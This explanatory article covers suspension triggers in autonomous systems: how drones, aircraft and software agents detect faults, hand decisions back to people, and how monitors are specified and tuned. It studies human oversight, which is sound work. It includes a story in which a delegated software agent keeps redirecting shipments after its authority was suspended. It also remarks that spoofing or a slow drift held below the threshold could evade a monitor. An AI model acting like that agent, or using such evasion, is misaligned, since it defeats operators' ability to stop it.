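# Suspension triggers for autonomous functions: when a machine should stop and return authority to people

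## What is a suspension trigger, and what happens when it fires?

A suspension trigger is a condition, set in advance, that when detected makes a machine stop a task it was doing by itself, do less of it, or return the decision to a person. The usual conditions are unreliable data, a lost link to the operator, doubt about whether an action is lawful, and unexpected behaviour by the machine. Autopilots, driverless cars, industrial plants and software agents all have triggers of some kind. Military systems rely on them most, because the operator may be far away, an enemy may be trying to deceive the sensors, and a wrong action can kill.

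An imaginary reconnaissance drone is allowed to fly its route, keep its camera on a moving vehicle, and nominate targets, which means adding objects to a list from which an officer later chooses. Each of these three tasks is an autonomous function, a task the system carries out without new human input. Each depends on a permission, which is an action the software may currently take without human approval.

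Partway through the flight, the radio link drops. The ground station has been sending a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals that shows the link and sender still work. When several in a row fail to arrive, a runtime monitor, the component that checks the system during operation, fires a trigger. The system keeps flying and tracking, but it loses its permission to nominate because no officer can see or correct the list.

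Then the drone loses its satellite position too, perhaps because an enemy transmitter is blocking the signal with interference (jamming) or a hillside is in the way. A second trigger fires, and the drone leaves its route for its fallback, the behaviour its designers chose for the time until a person takes over. It might circle, climb in search of a signal, or head home using its compass and motion sensors. The camera can still track the vehicle, but the vehicle's map coordinates are no longer reliable because the software works them out from the drone's own position. When the radio returns, the drone does not automatically regain permission to nominate. A recovery rule specifies what evidence is required first.

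A monitor can fire when the condition is absent (a false trigger) or fail to fire when it is present (a missed trigger). If the heartbeats were merely late, the drone's trigger was false. If the enemy had fed the receiver a false signal that it accepted as real (spoofing), the position would have appeared normal and the trigger would have been missed.

### One permission at a time

Suspension triggers make sense only if "autonomous" describes particular functions rather than the whole drone. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) object to the habit in military writing of applying the word to whole systems. They argue that a system can have autonomy in particular functions without being autonomous as a whole, so anyone who uses the word should state which functions it covers, within what limits, and how those limits work in operation. They would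 give more latitude to functions that gather intelligence and classify sensor data, but would require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a civilian use of software permissions, in which camera drones search rivers for drowning people. Each drone holds a role, such as searching or tracking, and each role carries permissions that a person can change in mid-flight. One permission lets the drone start tracking a suspected victim before anybody has confirmed the sighting. An operator might revoke it, while leaving the drone free to search, in weather the vision model wasn't properly trained for. Such weather is a case of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. The researchers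 developed the scheme as a requirements model, partly with firefighters, and had not yet built it into their working system.

Functions listed as separate permissions can depend on the same data. In the imaginary drone, one lost signal spoiled both the route and the target coordinates, so a designer who suspends one permission has to trace what else uses that data. Delegation causes similar trouble. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, imagines a military logistics system whose operator finds unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work keeps issuing changes through a separate service. In that story a person gave the order, but a trigger that switched off the permission in only one place would fail in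 the same way.

### Stopping, narrowing, asking, handing over

When a suspension trigger fires, the machine stops performing the function. A system that nominates targets can simply stop, since an empty list does no immediate harm. But a drone that stops flying will fall, so its designer has to specify what it does instead. Most drones already have triggers that make them land where they are or return to their launch point when the battery runs low or a part malfunctions.

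Narrowing keeps the function running within tighter limits. The drone might keep following the vehicle it already has in view but not start following another. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a search drone normally picks its own altitude and speed, and the operator shrinks the range of values it can choose from.

When the machine asks a person, it keeps doing the work, but the person has the final say. For example, when a river drone with little autonomy detects a likely victim, it requests confirmation before it starts to track. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012), a survey of research on automation that changes its behaviour during use, distinguishes management by permission, in which the machine waits until the person agrees, from management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the person objects. The choice between them therefore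 determines whether the machine acts when the operator does not reply, for instance because the radio has failed.

Handing over full control gives the person the task. The transfer can be small. Feigh and colleagues cite a naval combat system that classifies targets automatically but switches to manual mode when it has difficulty identifying one, so the operator handles the hard cases and the software handles the routine ones. Both asking and handing over are forms of handback, the transfer of a decision from the machine to a person who can make it. While the imaginary drone's radio is dead, there is no such person, so its only options are stopping and narrowing.

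Responsibility does not always transfer with the task, either. Feigh and colleagues distinguish between who performs a function, who has the authority to change how it runs, and who answers for the result. A badly designed trigger can create a mismatch among these roles. For instance, it may leave a commander answerable for a mission while taking away the means of carrying it out. Following the human-factors researcher David Woods, they describe this situation as a double bind between authority and responsibility.

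### Stop buttons and fences

A person can also suspend a function by pressing a stop button, and the result may look the same from outside. But the button helps only if someone is watching, understands what is going wrong and can still reach the machine. With a trigger, a monitor has to detect the problem, which it can do only if someone foresaw the condition and the monitor is able to detect it. Human-factors researchers make this distinction by calling automation *adaptable* if it changes when a person orders it to, and *adaptive* if it changes when the system's own assessment calls for it.

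A fixed limit, such as a boundary on the map that the drone may never cross, involves no suspension, because the drone never had permission to fly past it. The limit applies from take-off to landing. But software can enforce a boundary only while it has a reliable position, so a drone with a geographic limit also needs a trigger that fires when its position becomes doubtful.

Feigh and colleagues use the word "trigger" more broadly. They sort triggers into five classes, according to whether the prompt comes from the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, or time and place. A direct request by the operator counts, and so does arrival at a location. This broad use is reasonable for cataloguing everything that can change how automation behaves. The narrower use is better for asking how far a machine can be relied on to suspend itself, because an inattentive operator, a faulty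 sensor and a badly drawn boundary need different fixes.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

People who call a system adaptive may mean that its degree of autonomy changes with conditions, or that the thresholds behind those changes move as well. The river drones' vision model gives each detection a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone may start tracking by itself at 0.8. It then asks for confirmation of a detection at 0.75 but immediately tracks one at 0.85. Its autonomy varies between detections, but the rule is the same on every flight and an operator can learn it. If the threshold also moves, rising to 0.9 in fog for example, the drone asks for confirmation at 0.85 too.

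Agrawal and colleagues list changing a confidence threshold and disabling a permission as ways to reduce autonomy. They also ask designers which changes a person must make during the mission and which can follow clearly defined rules. Thresholds may need to change because a setting that suits a clear morning may be dangerous in smoke, and because a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed drowning.

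Their most instructive example came from discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard. A drone with a low battery normally flies home. But if it had found the sailor and no other drone or rescue unit was nearby, the software would switch off that return, so that the drone would come down on the water and serve as a beacon. This is surely the right behaviour, but a crew who had learned to expect the drone back when its battery was low would be wrong when it mattered most. The designers therefore let a person switch the return back on.

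Flexible automation is harder to predict. Operators build a mental model of how the automation behaves, and Feigh and colleagues suspect that designers have avoided some kinds of adaptation because they make that behaviour inconsistent. Agrawal and colleagues cite research in which frequent changes in autonomy levels reduced operators' awareness of the situation and forced them to keep re-evaluating what the machines were doing. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviews work on drone swarms whose autonomy shifts with the operator's mental state, as estimated from brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movement. He warns that operators may not understand why the level has changed or which measurement changed it.

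These concerns apply to changing autonomy in general, and none of the three works isolates the added difficulty of a moving threshold. A moving threshold does seem to add some, because the operator has to know the current threshold as well as the score, and a tester has to cover every setting the threshold can take.

### Where the idea comes from

Most early research addressed the opposite problem of when the machine should take work *from* the pilot. Adaptive automation, which a NASA technical memorandum introduced as a new area of design, grew largely out of concern for overloaded humans. Feigh and colleagues trace it back to William Rouse's "adaptive aiding" of 1988 and to several papers of the 1990s in which Raja Parasuraman and his co-authors classified the events that could trigger a change. In 2000 Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the older single scale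 of automation, which ran from all-human to all-machine, by grading each stage of information processing separately. A system could then rank high on gathering information and low on choosing an action, which is close to the view that autonomy belongs to functions.

An adaptive system needs conditions for starting an adaptation, for keeping it going and for ending it. A suspension trigger is a condition for ending it. According to Feigh and colleagues, researchers had concentrated on how adaptations start and paid less attention to how long they last and how they end, although unexpected autopilot disengagements had already caused accidents.

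Research on adjustable autonomy came closer to the present question because it examined when software should give up a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) lists four rules that others had proposed. Software should transfer control when the expected benefit of doing so exceeds that of deciding alone, when uncertainty is high, when a mistake could do serious harm, or when it lacks the ability to decide. All four could serve as triggers today, but they treat the transfer as a single event, and Scerri and his colleagues discovered the problem with this through experience in their own office.

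Researchers gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant that could, among other things, reschedule meetings. In the first version, an assistant that had passed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for the answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time-out, so that the assistant acted by itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third correctly applied a rule it had learned and postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

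Their remedy was to plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance, including moves that buy time, such as one long postponement. They write H(5)A for the plan "give the human five minutes, then let the agent decide". For a waiting time *T*, the expected value of such a plan is

$$EU=\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt+\left(\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt\right)[Q_A(T)-W(T)]$$

Here *P(t)* is the probability density of the person answering at time *t*, *Q* with its subscript is the expected quality of the human's or the agent's decision, and *W* is the loss from waiting. The first term covers the case where the person answers in time, and the second covers the case where the person doesn't answer and the machine decides. The formula shows that the five-minute rule was flawed because it fixed *T* without regard to how bad the machine's own decision was likely to be.

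The improved system made many thousands of these choices over several months, and its designers judged them sensible. Scheduling is a relatively easy test, however, because an office can observe how quickly people answer and can tolerate a cancelled meeting. A military designer may have very little evidence for *P(t)* when someone is jamming the link.

### Synthesized Command and Control

The most recent proposals come from Elise Annett and James Giordano, both at the US National Defense University, whose model is called Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. In their 2025 essay, they call for "intervention protocols" and "mission-execution cutoffs", and want every anomaly in logic, sensing or behaviour to produce a signal that a human can recognise in time to act before the consequences arrive. These are recognisably suspension triggers, but the essay does not specify how large an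 anomaly must be, what should happen if a signal goes unanswered, or how a cutoff is lifted.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) adds a scale of five autonomy levels, from software that assists a human decision-maker to systems that direct themselves in complex environments. Mission and risk determine the level. Human checkpoints are mandatory at "defined escalation thresholds", but the essay does not define those thresholds. It calls for deeper human involvement in high-risk situations and allows more autonomy, with safeguards, in time-sensitive ones. A strike on a target that is about to disappear is both high-risk and time-sensitive, and the essay gives no way to decide which consideration should take priority.

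*Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense a month later by the same two authors, argues against relying on such pauses at all. By the time software requests approval for a particular strike, they contend, earlier automated choices about where to position forces and which targets to prioritize have already narrowed the human's options. Pausing at every earlier step would lose the speed that made the software attractive. They would rather build the commander's intent into the software, so that this intent constrains every step.

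The objection is serious for anyone who would put a single trigger at the end of a long chain of decisions, but the paper's alternative is unclear. It represents the machine's behaviour as a spectrum, *A(f)*, with slow components for lasting objectives and fast ones for reactions to events. A weighting function, *W(f)*, strengthens or weakens each component according to priorities, risk and conditions. The text defines the result, *S(f)*, as the behaviour the system actually shows, but the caption to the accompanying figure uses the same symbol for supervisory constraints. Neither explains how to measure the spectrum of a drone's behaviour or where the weights come from. A weight of zero might amount to a suspension, but the paper does not say so. It favours using fuzzy logic (mathematics for statements that are partly true) to shift authority between human and machine by degrees, rather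 than transferring it outright.

Graded authority still has to end in yes-or-no actions. A vehicle is either on the target list or not, so the weighting must include a value at which the drone stops nominating targets, and that value is a threshold whatever its designers call it. The Breaking Defense essay makes commanders responsible for "transition conditions" that govern behaviour across contexts, but gives no example of one. *AI Versus AI*, a journal article by Annett and Giordano that the university's research institute announced in August 2026, presents the model as a synthesis of human cognition and artificial intelligence. An engineer working from the three essays alone could not tell whether the imaginary drone should keep nominating targets after it lost radio contact.

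## How is a trigger specified?

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a backup driver killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, recount that the car's vision system detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. The car did not brake, because Uber had disabled emergency braking in that situation to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", and its engineers had not designed the system to alert the driver.

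A complete specification therefore covers more than the condition. It has six parts:

- the measured quantity, and how often the system measures it
- the threshold, which is the value at which the quantity counts as abnormal
- the persistence time, which is how long the quantity must stay past the threshold before the trigger fires
- the permission that the system loses
- the fallback
- the people whom the system tells

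*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, has a similar list. It leaves out persistence but adds a deadline for the response, a person or body responsible for resolving the event, and the assumption the measurement is meant to check. Writing down the assumption is useful because the measured quantity is only a stand-in for it. For the imaginary reconnaissance drone, the assumption is that an officer can see and correct the target list, but the drone measures heartbeats, which can keep arriving while the officer is out of the room.

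### One trigger written out

Abraham and her co-authors wrote their rules for the river-rescue drones that Agrawal and colleagues also worked on. Besides the vision model's confidence score for each possible victim, the drone has a separate estimate of whether the model is reliable in the present conditions. The rules are:

1. If the score reaches the detection threshold and the model is reliable, the drone starts tracking and notifies the operator.
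2. If the score reaches the detection threshold but the model is unreliable, the drone sends a high-priority alert and asks permission to track.
3. If the score falls between a lower alert threshold and the detection threshold, the drone sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its current task.

The model counts as unreliable when its uncertainty exceeds a limit, or when the scene differs too much from its training data. In the worked example, the drone detects a possible victim in the snow with a score of 0.43, above the detection threshold of 0.4. It would start tracking in weather that was well represented in the training data. But the data contained too little snow, so the drone refers the sighting to the operator, who can confirm it, reject it or request more images.

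These rules define a suspension trigger, but an incomplete one. The table fills the gaps with invented figures.

| Part | Published rules | Completed version |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Model uncertainty; match between scene and training data | The same two, measured once a second |
| Threshold | Two limits without values | Uncertainty above 0.3, or match below 0.6 |
| Persistence time | None | Three readings in a row |
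| Permission lost | To start tracking without approval | The same |
| Fallback | None beyond asking | Circle the sighting and send video; after 60 seconds without an answer, mark the spot and resume the search |
| Who is told | The operator | The operator; after 20 seconds without an answer, the mission commander too |

Abraham and colleagues propose a hysteresis band, in which the model becomes "unreliable" at one level of uncertainty and "reliable" again only at a lower one. This prevents a reading that hovers around the limit from switching the drone back and forth. They left testing the thresholds to future work.

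The missing time-out is the most serious gap. Resuming the search may abandon a drowning person, while tracking without approval may tie up a drone over a floating log. Which is worse depends on how many other drones are searching and how cold the water is. The drone has to do something after sixty seconds, so if nobody makes that choice in the specification, a programmer will make it by accident.

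Writing out the rules also exposes two problems that are easy to miss in the prose. The rule for low scores ignores reliability. In snow, the model might give a real swimmer a score of 0.3, and the drone would fly on after sending a low-priority alert or none. The trigger also protects only against acting on an unreliable sighting, not against overlooking a person.

The other problem is operator overload. If several drones raise alerts at once and the operator cannot keep up, Abraham and colleagues would rank the alerts and let the remaining drones act autonomously until the operator is free. But a snowstorm affects every drone on the river, so it would overload the operator with alerts while also making the vision model unreliable. Some drones would then be allowed to act autonomously again in the conditions that had triggered the alerts.

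### A simple controller behind a complex one

A river drone can circle while it waits for a person to answer, but an aircraft diving towards the ground needs a fallback that works immediately without one. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller is ready to take over from a complex one. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998 and its use in aerospace to Sha in 2001. Sha described the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

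The complex controller may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. The proof is needed for the two simpler parts, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains: a fallback controller that keeps the system stable and safe, perhaps at some cost in performance, and a decision module that chooses between the controllers. In every control cycle, which may last a fraction of a second, the following happens:

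1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the system would reach if it carried out that command for one cycle.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from that predicted state.
4. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise the fallback takes control.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give this procedure as an algorithm, which amounts to

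$$u_{\text{act}}=\begin{cases}u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x,u_{\text{des}})\in C_S\\ u_b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the present state, *u*<sub>des</sub> the complex controller's command, *u*<sub>b</sub> the fallback's command and *u*<sub>act</sub> the command the machine carries out. *F* predicts the next state. *C*<sub>S</sub> is the safe set, the states from which the fallback can avoid harm indefinitely. If the system starts inside the safe set, it stays there, because the fallback's command replaces any command that would take it outside, and by definition the fallback keeps it inside. This holds whatever the complex controller does, provided that the prediction is accurate and the monitor and fallback both run.

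The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and her co-authors give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A trigger that fired only when the car broke the rule "do not touch the wall" would always be too late.

For a vehicle heading straight at an obstacle, the boundary is easy to work out. At speed *v*, with a maximum deceleration *a*, the vehicle needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. It also covers *vτ* during the time *τ* before the brakes act, so the switch must come while the remaining distance *d* satisfies

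$$d \ge v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A drone flying at 15 metres a second that can slow down by 5 metres a second every second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If its monitor checks once a second and the brakes take another half-second to respond, *τ* can reach 1.5 seconds, which adds another 22.5 metres. The threshold should therefore be 45 metres, half of it to allow for the delay. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same precaution in general form: designers shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long one cycle lasts.

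### When the fallback sets the threshold

The F-16 fighter has a trigger of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio when the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

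Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the pull-up began now. It fires when that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain, rather than at a fixed minimum altitude. The trigger therefore depends on the fallback manoeuvre. If the pull-up were gentler, the trigger would have to fire earlier.

Engineers can find the edge of the safe set by simulating the fallback in every cycle or by computing the whole set before the flight. Computing it beforehand leaves less work for the onboard computer, but for complicated machines the calculation may be impossible, or may give a set so cautious that the fallback intervenes far too often. Simulation copes better with a changing environment, but its forecasts become less accurate further into the future. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that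 any switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the fallback can recover.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the requirement to prove the fallback controller in advance with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback. The system always holds a plan that has passed the check, and follows it if the controllers fail to produce another that passes. In a case study with groups of F-16s, they prove that the scheme prevents collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

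Aviation has an industry standard for these designs, F3269, which the standards body ASTM first published in 2017. In the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), ASTM calls for a safety monitor that disengages a complex function and starts a recovery function when the complex one is malfunctioning or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state. ASTM offers this monitoring as an alternative to proving before flight that complex software will behave properly. Nagarajan and colleagues, who took part in the revision, describe two further components, an input manager that checks data before the monitor uses it and a switch that carries out the monitor's decision.

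Their most useful rule is that every point of the intended operation must be covered by a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid operation at that point. Suppose the imaginary reconnaissance drone's only fallback when it loses its satellite position is to circle. In a narrow valley it would hit the hillside, so under this rule it may not enter the valley unless it has another fallback.

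The right fallback depends on the machine. A robot that is carrying a person, for example, may have to put them down before it stops. Spacecraft have long had a basic fallback called safe mode, in which a satellite with a fault recharges from its solar panels and tries to contact the ground. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes US Air Force research on less drastic interventions that keep the satellite on its mission. One filter changes a neural network's command only as much as the safety limits require, which narrows the function without suspending it. Operators set and rank those limits in the prototype interface.

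Ranking matters because two triggers can fire at once. For example, a drone may be about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, and it may have to cross the boundary to avoid the ground. A specification that treats each trigger separately doesn't establish which one takes priority.

Some conditions should also block a trigger. The requirements for Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, forbid an automatic pull-up during landing or aerial refuelling, at speeds too low for the manoeuvre, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. If the navigation unit is broken, for example, an automatic pull-up might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The tutorial on run-time assurance credits this order with winning the pilots' acceptance.

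All these guarantees depend on engineers being able to define the safe set mathematically. Limits on height above terrain and distance to a wall can easily be written as inequalities, but the lawfulness of a target cannot. For that kind of trigger, the Simplex architecture is still a useful way to arrange the components, but there is no proof that the system will stay within the safe set.

### False triggers against missed ones

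Making a trigger more sensitive reduces missed triggers but produces more false ones. One pilot told the developers of Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. False triggers matter less for lift doors, because a door that reopens unnecessarily is a minor annoyance, while one that closes on a person can hurt them.

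The developers used a 1995 study to define when an automatic pull-up starts too early. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started the recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the developers derived a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic pull-up counted as a nuisance if it began 1.5 seconds or more before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. The trigger therefore has to fire within the 1.5 seconds before that moment, because pilots lose patience with it if it fires earlier and the aircraft crashes if it fires later.

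Even very small error rates add up when a monitor runs continuously. Suppose that it checks once a second and each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. An hour contains 3,600 checks, so the expected number of false triggers is

$$3{,}600\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=0.36\text{ per hour}$$

If each trigger fires falsely about once every 2.8 hours, a drone with 20 of them would average 7.2 false triggers an hour, and its operator would have to restore permissions about every eight minutes.

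A persistence time reduces false alarms by requiring several bad readings in a row before the trigger fires. Requiring three would cut the chance of a false alarm at any given second to about one in a trillion if errors in successive readings were independent. The true gain is much smaller because real errors tend to persist. Glare that confuses a camera now, for example, will probably still be there a second later. Waiting for the third reading also delays the trigger by two seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 15 metres a second travels 30 metres.

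The rarity of real hazards causes more trouble. Suppose that a hazard occurs in 1 mission of 1,000, that the trigger detects 95% of hazards, and that it fires falsely in 2% of missions without one. In 100,000 missions:

| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays silent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazard present | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No hazard | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

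Only 95 of the 2,093 triggers are genuine, or about 4.5%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, with *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false-trigger rate and *r* for the frequency of hazards:

$$P(\text{hazard}\mid\text{trigger})=\frac{Dr}{Dr+F(1-r)}=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.02\times0.999}\approx0.045$$

An operator who has learned from experience that 21 out of 22 triggers are false will be slow to believe the next one. Even 100% detection would raise the share of genuine triggers only to 4.8%. Lowering the false rate helps far more. If it fell from 2% to just under 0.1%, half of the triggers would be genuine.

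The share of triggers that are genuine also depends on where the drone flies. If the same drone, with the same software, flies where an enemy jams signals on one mission in ten, 84% of its triggers are genuine. A crew that learned in training to dismiss the alarm would then be dismissing a warning that is usually right.

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false-trigger rate to 0.2% and detection to 80%. Over 100,000 missions, false triggers fall from 1,998 to about 200, while missed hazards rise from 5 to 20. That is about 120 fewer false triggers for each extra miss, so the stricter threshold is better only if a missed hazard does less harm than about 120 false triggers. A false trigger that sends a camera drone home too early may waste an hour's work, while one that leaves a patrol without cover under fire may lead to deaths, so it makes little sense to use the same ratio of harm for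 all missions.

Graded responses make it easier to choose a threshold. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) propose that crossing a threshold should at first only narrow the range of permitted actions. If the breach persists, the system adopts a more conservative policy, and if high risk continues, it needs a person's approval before it commits to any action. A false alarm at the lowest level then does little harm, so designers can set that level to trigger easily. Under this proposal, designers would tune the thresholds to balance missed detections, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload.

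### Two votes out of three

Moving a threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Redundant sensors can reduce both. In two-out-of-three voting, the system measures the same condition with three sensors and follows the majority. Let *p* be the probability that one sensor is wrong on a given check. The vote fails if exactly two sensors are wrong, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three are, which has probability *p*³. Together these give

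$$P_{\text{fail}}=3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

With *p* = 0.01, the vote's failure probability is 0.000298, about 1/34 that of a single sensor. The formula applies to both misses and false alarms. Three monitors that each miss 5% of hazards would together miss about 0.7%, and the earlier rate of 0.36 false triggers an hour would fall to about one every 9,000 hours.

All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently. Three satellite receivers on one drone do not, since a single jammer silences all of them. Let *c* be the probability of a shared failure that makes all three wrong at once, and *q* the probability that a sensor fails by itself when there is no shared failure. Then

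$$P_{\text{fail}}=c+(1-c)(3q^2-2q^3)$$

Suppose that each sensor is still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of those errors have a shared cause, so that *c* = 0.001 and *q* is about 0.009. The vote now fails with a probability of about 0.00124. The improvement over a single sensor has shrunk from 34-fold to 8-fold, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of the remaining failures. Adding sensors of the same type would not bring the failure probability below 0.001. If every error has a shared cause, three sensors are as unreliable as one.

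Different types of sensor can still share sources of error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists clocks, calibration, processors, power supplies, training data and sensitivity to the environment. Voting can even make the result worse, because two satellite receivers that accept the same false signal will outvote a motion sensor that has the position right. Dai and his co-authors object similarly to using one AI model to check another, since the two often share data and blind spots.

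The monitor and the fallback can also share a cause of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A crash in the underlying operating system can disable the decision module or the fallback controller, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Auto GCAS has separate hardware and software checks to reduce such single points of failure. This is a reason for a drone designer to put the monitor and fallback on their own processor and power supply before buying a third copy of any sensor.

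### Catching a slow drift

A threshold on single readings is good at catching sudden jumps and poor at catching slow changes, because each reading may look acceptable by itself. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for industrial quality control, adds up small deviations until they amount to something. After each reading *x<sub>t</sub>*, the monitor updates a running total that starts at zero:

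$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-\mu_0-k)$$

The trigger fires when the running total *S<sub>t</sub>* exceeds the limit *h*. Here *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the normal average of the readings, and the allowance *k* is the deviation permitted at each step before any is added to the total. Taking the maximum with zero keeps a long run of good readings from pushing the total below zero, which could hide a later fault.

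For example, the drone might compare its satellite position with the position estimated from its motion sensors, and record how far east the first is of the second. These readings normally average zero and are measured in standard deviations of their usual scatter. With *k* = 0.5, readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. No single reading is unusual, but the total keeps rising. A second total would be used to detect drift to the west.

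A cumulative sum can detect a small, lasting shift much sooner than a single-reading threshold. Suppose that the scatter follows a bell curve, that readings are independent and arrive once a second, and that the average then shifts by one unit. A single-reading threshold with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 lies at 3.72 units and takes about five minutes on average to detect the shift. A cumulative sum with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 7.35 has about the same rate of false alarms and detects the shift in about 15 seconds. The single-reading threshold is faster for a sudden jump of five units, usually firing at the first reading, while the cumulative sum needs about two. A designer can run both, but then has to count the false alarms of both.

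Raising *h* lengthens the delay, but it lengthens the time between false triggers much more. For a shift of size *δ* larger than *k*, the delay is roughly *h*/(*δ* − *k*) readings, so it grows in proportion to *h*, while the time between false triggers grows exponentially. In the example, raising *h* from 5 to 7.35 increases the delay from about 10 seconds to 15, and the average time between false triggers from about a quarter of an hour to 2.8 hours.

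The allowance *k* determines which drifts the test detects well. A common choice is half the smallest shift that matters. If *k* is too small, ordinary scatter accumulates and *h* has to be raised to compensate. If *k* is too large, the test can miss slow drifts. With *k* = 1, and *h* adjusted to keep the same rate of false triggers, the monitor would detect a two-unit shift about a second sooner but a one-unit shift some ten seconds later. A drift that stays below *k* hardly accumulates, so a patient attacker could use one to avoid the trigger.

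Errors in real navigation data are not independent. For example, a receiver beside a cliff may be wrong in the same direction for a minute. Such runs of errors push the sum up and cause more false triggers than these figures suggest, so designers have to set *k* and *h* from recorded flights. The delay also has to leave enough time for the fallback to work. A 15-second delay in detecting a position error is probably acceptable for a drone circling high above a river, but it would be too long for a case like the F-16 over Arizona, which lost more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

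## How well can a system tell that its data cannot be trusted?

Missing data is the easiest to detect. If a camera normally delivers 30 frames a second and has delivered none for half a second, a timer can trigger a suspension. A frozen camera is a little harder to detect because it keeps sending frames. But images from a working camera always contain random noise, so two identical frames in a row point to a fault. Range checks catch impossible readings, such as an altitude that jumps by 200 metres in a tenth of a second.

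Checks on the timing, variation and brightness of camera frames can miss a fault such as a wet lens, which may leave all three normal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore recommends simultaneously monitoring the sensor data, the surrounding conditions, the flow of data, the model's response time and its outputs.

### Sensors that disagree

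Two sensors that measure the same quantity can expose a fault that neither would reveal alone. Suppose that a drone's satellite receiver gives an altitude of 120 metres and its barometer gives 105. The receiver's errors have a standard deviation of 4 metres and the barometer's 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres, and the monitor computes

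$$z=\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}=\frac{|120-105|}{5}=3$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, *z* reaches 3 by chance about once in 370 checks, so a monitor that checks several times a second needs a higher threshold or a rule that *z* must stay above the threshold for a set time.

The comparison shows that a sensor is faulty but not which one. Physics can sometimes identify it. If the altitude reported by the satellite receiver rises by 15 metres within a second while the motors run at constant power, the receiver is probably faulty.

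Cross-checks also need readings from the same moment. If a machine is moving at 15 metres a second, two perfect position readings taken a fifth of a second apart differ by 3 metres. The sensors' typical errors must also stay as they were in testing, and the sensors must not fail together. In 2009, ice blocked several airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 at almost the same time.

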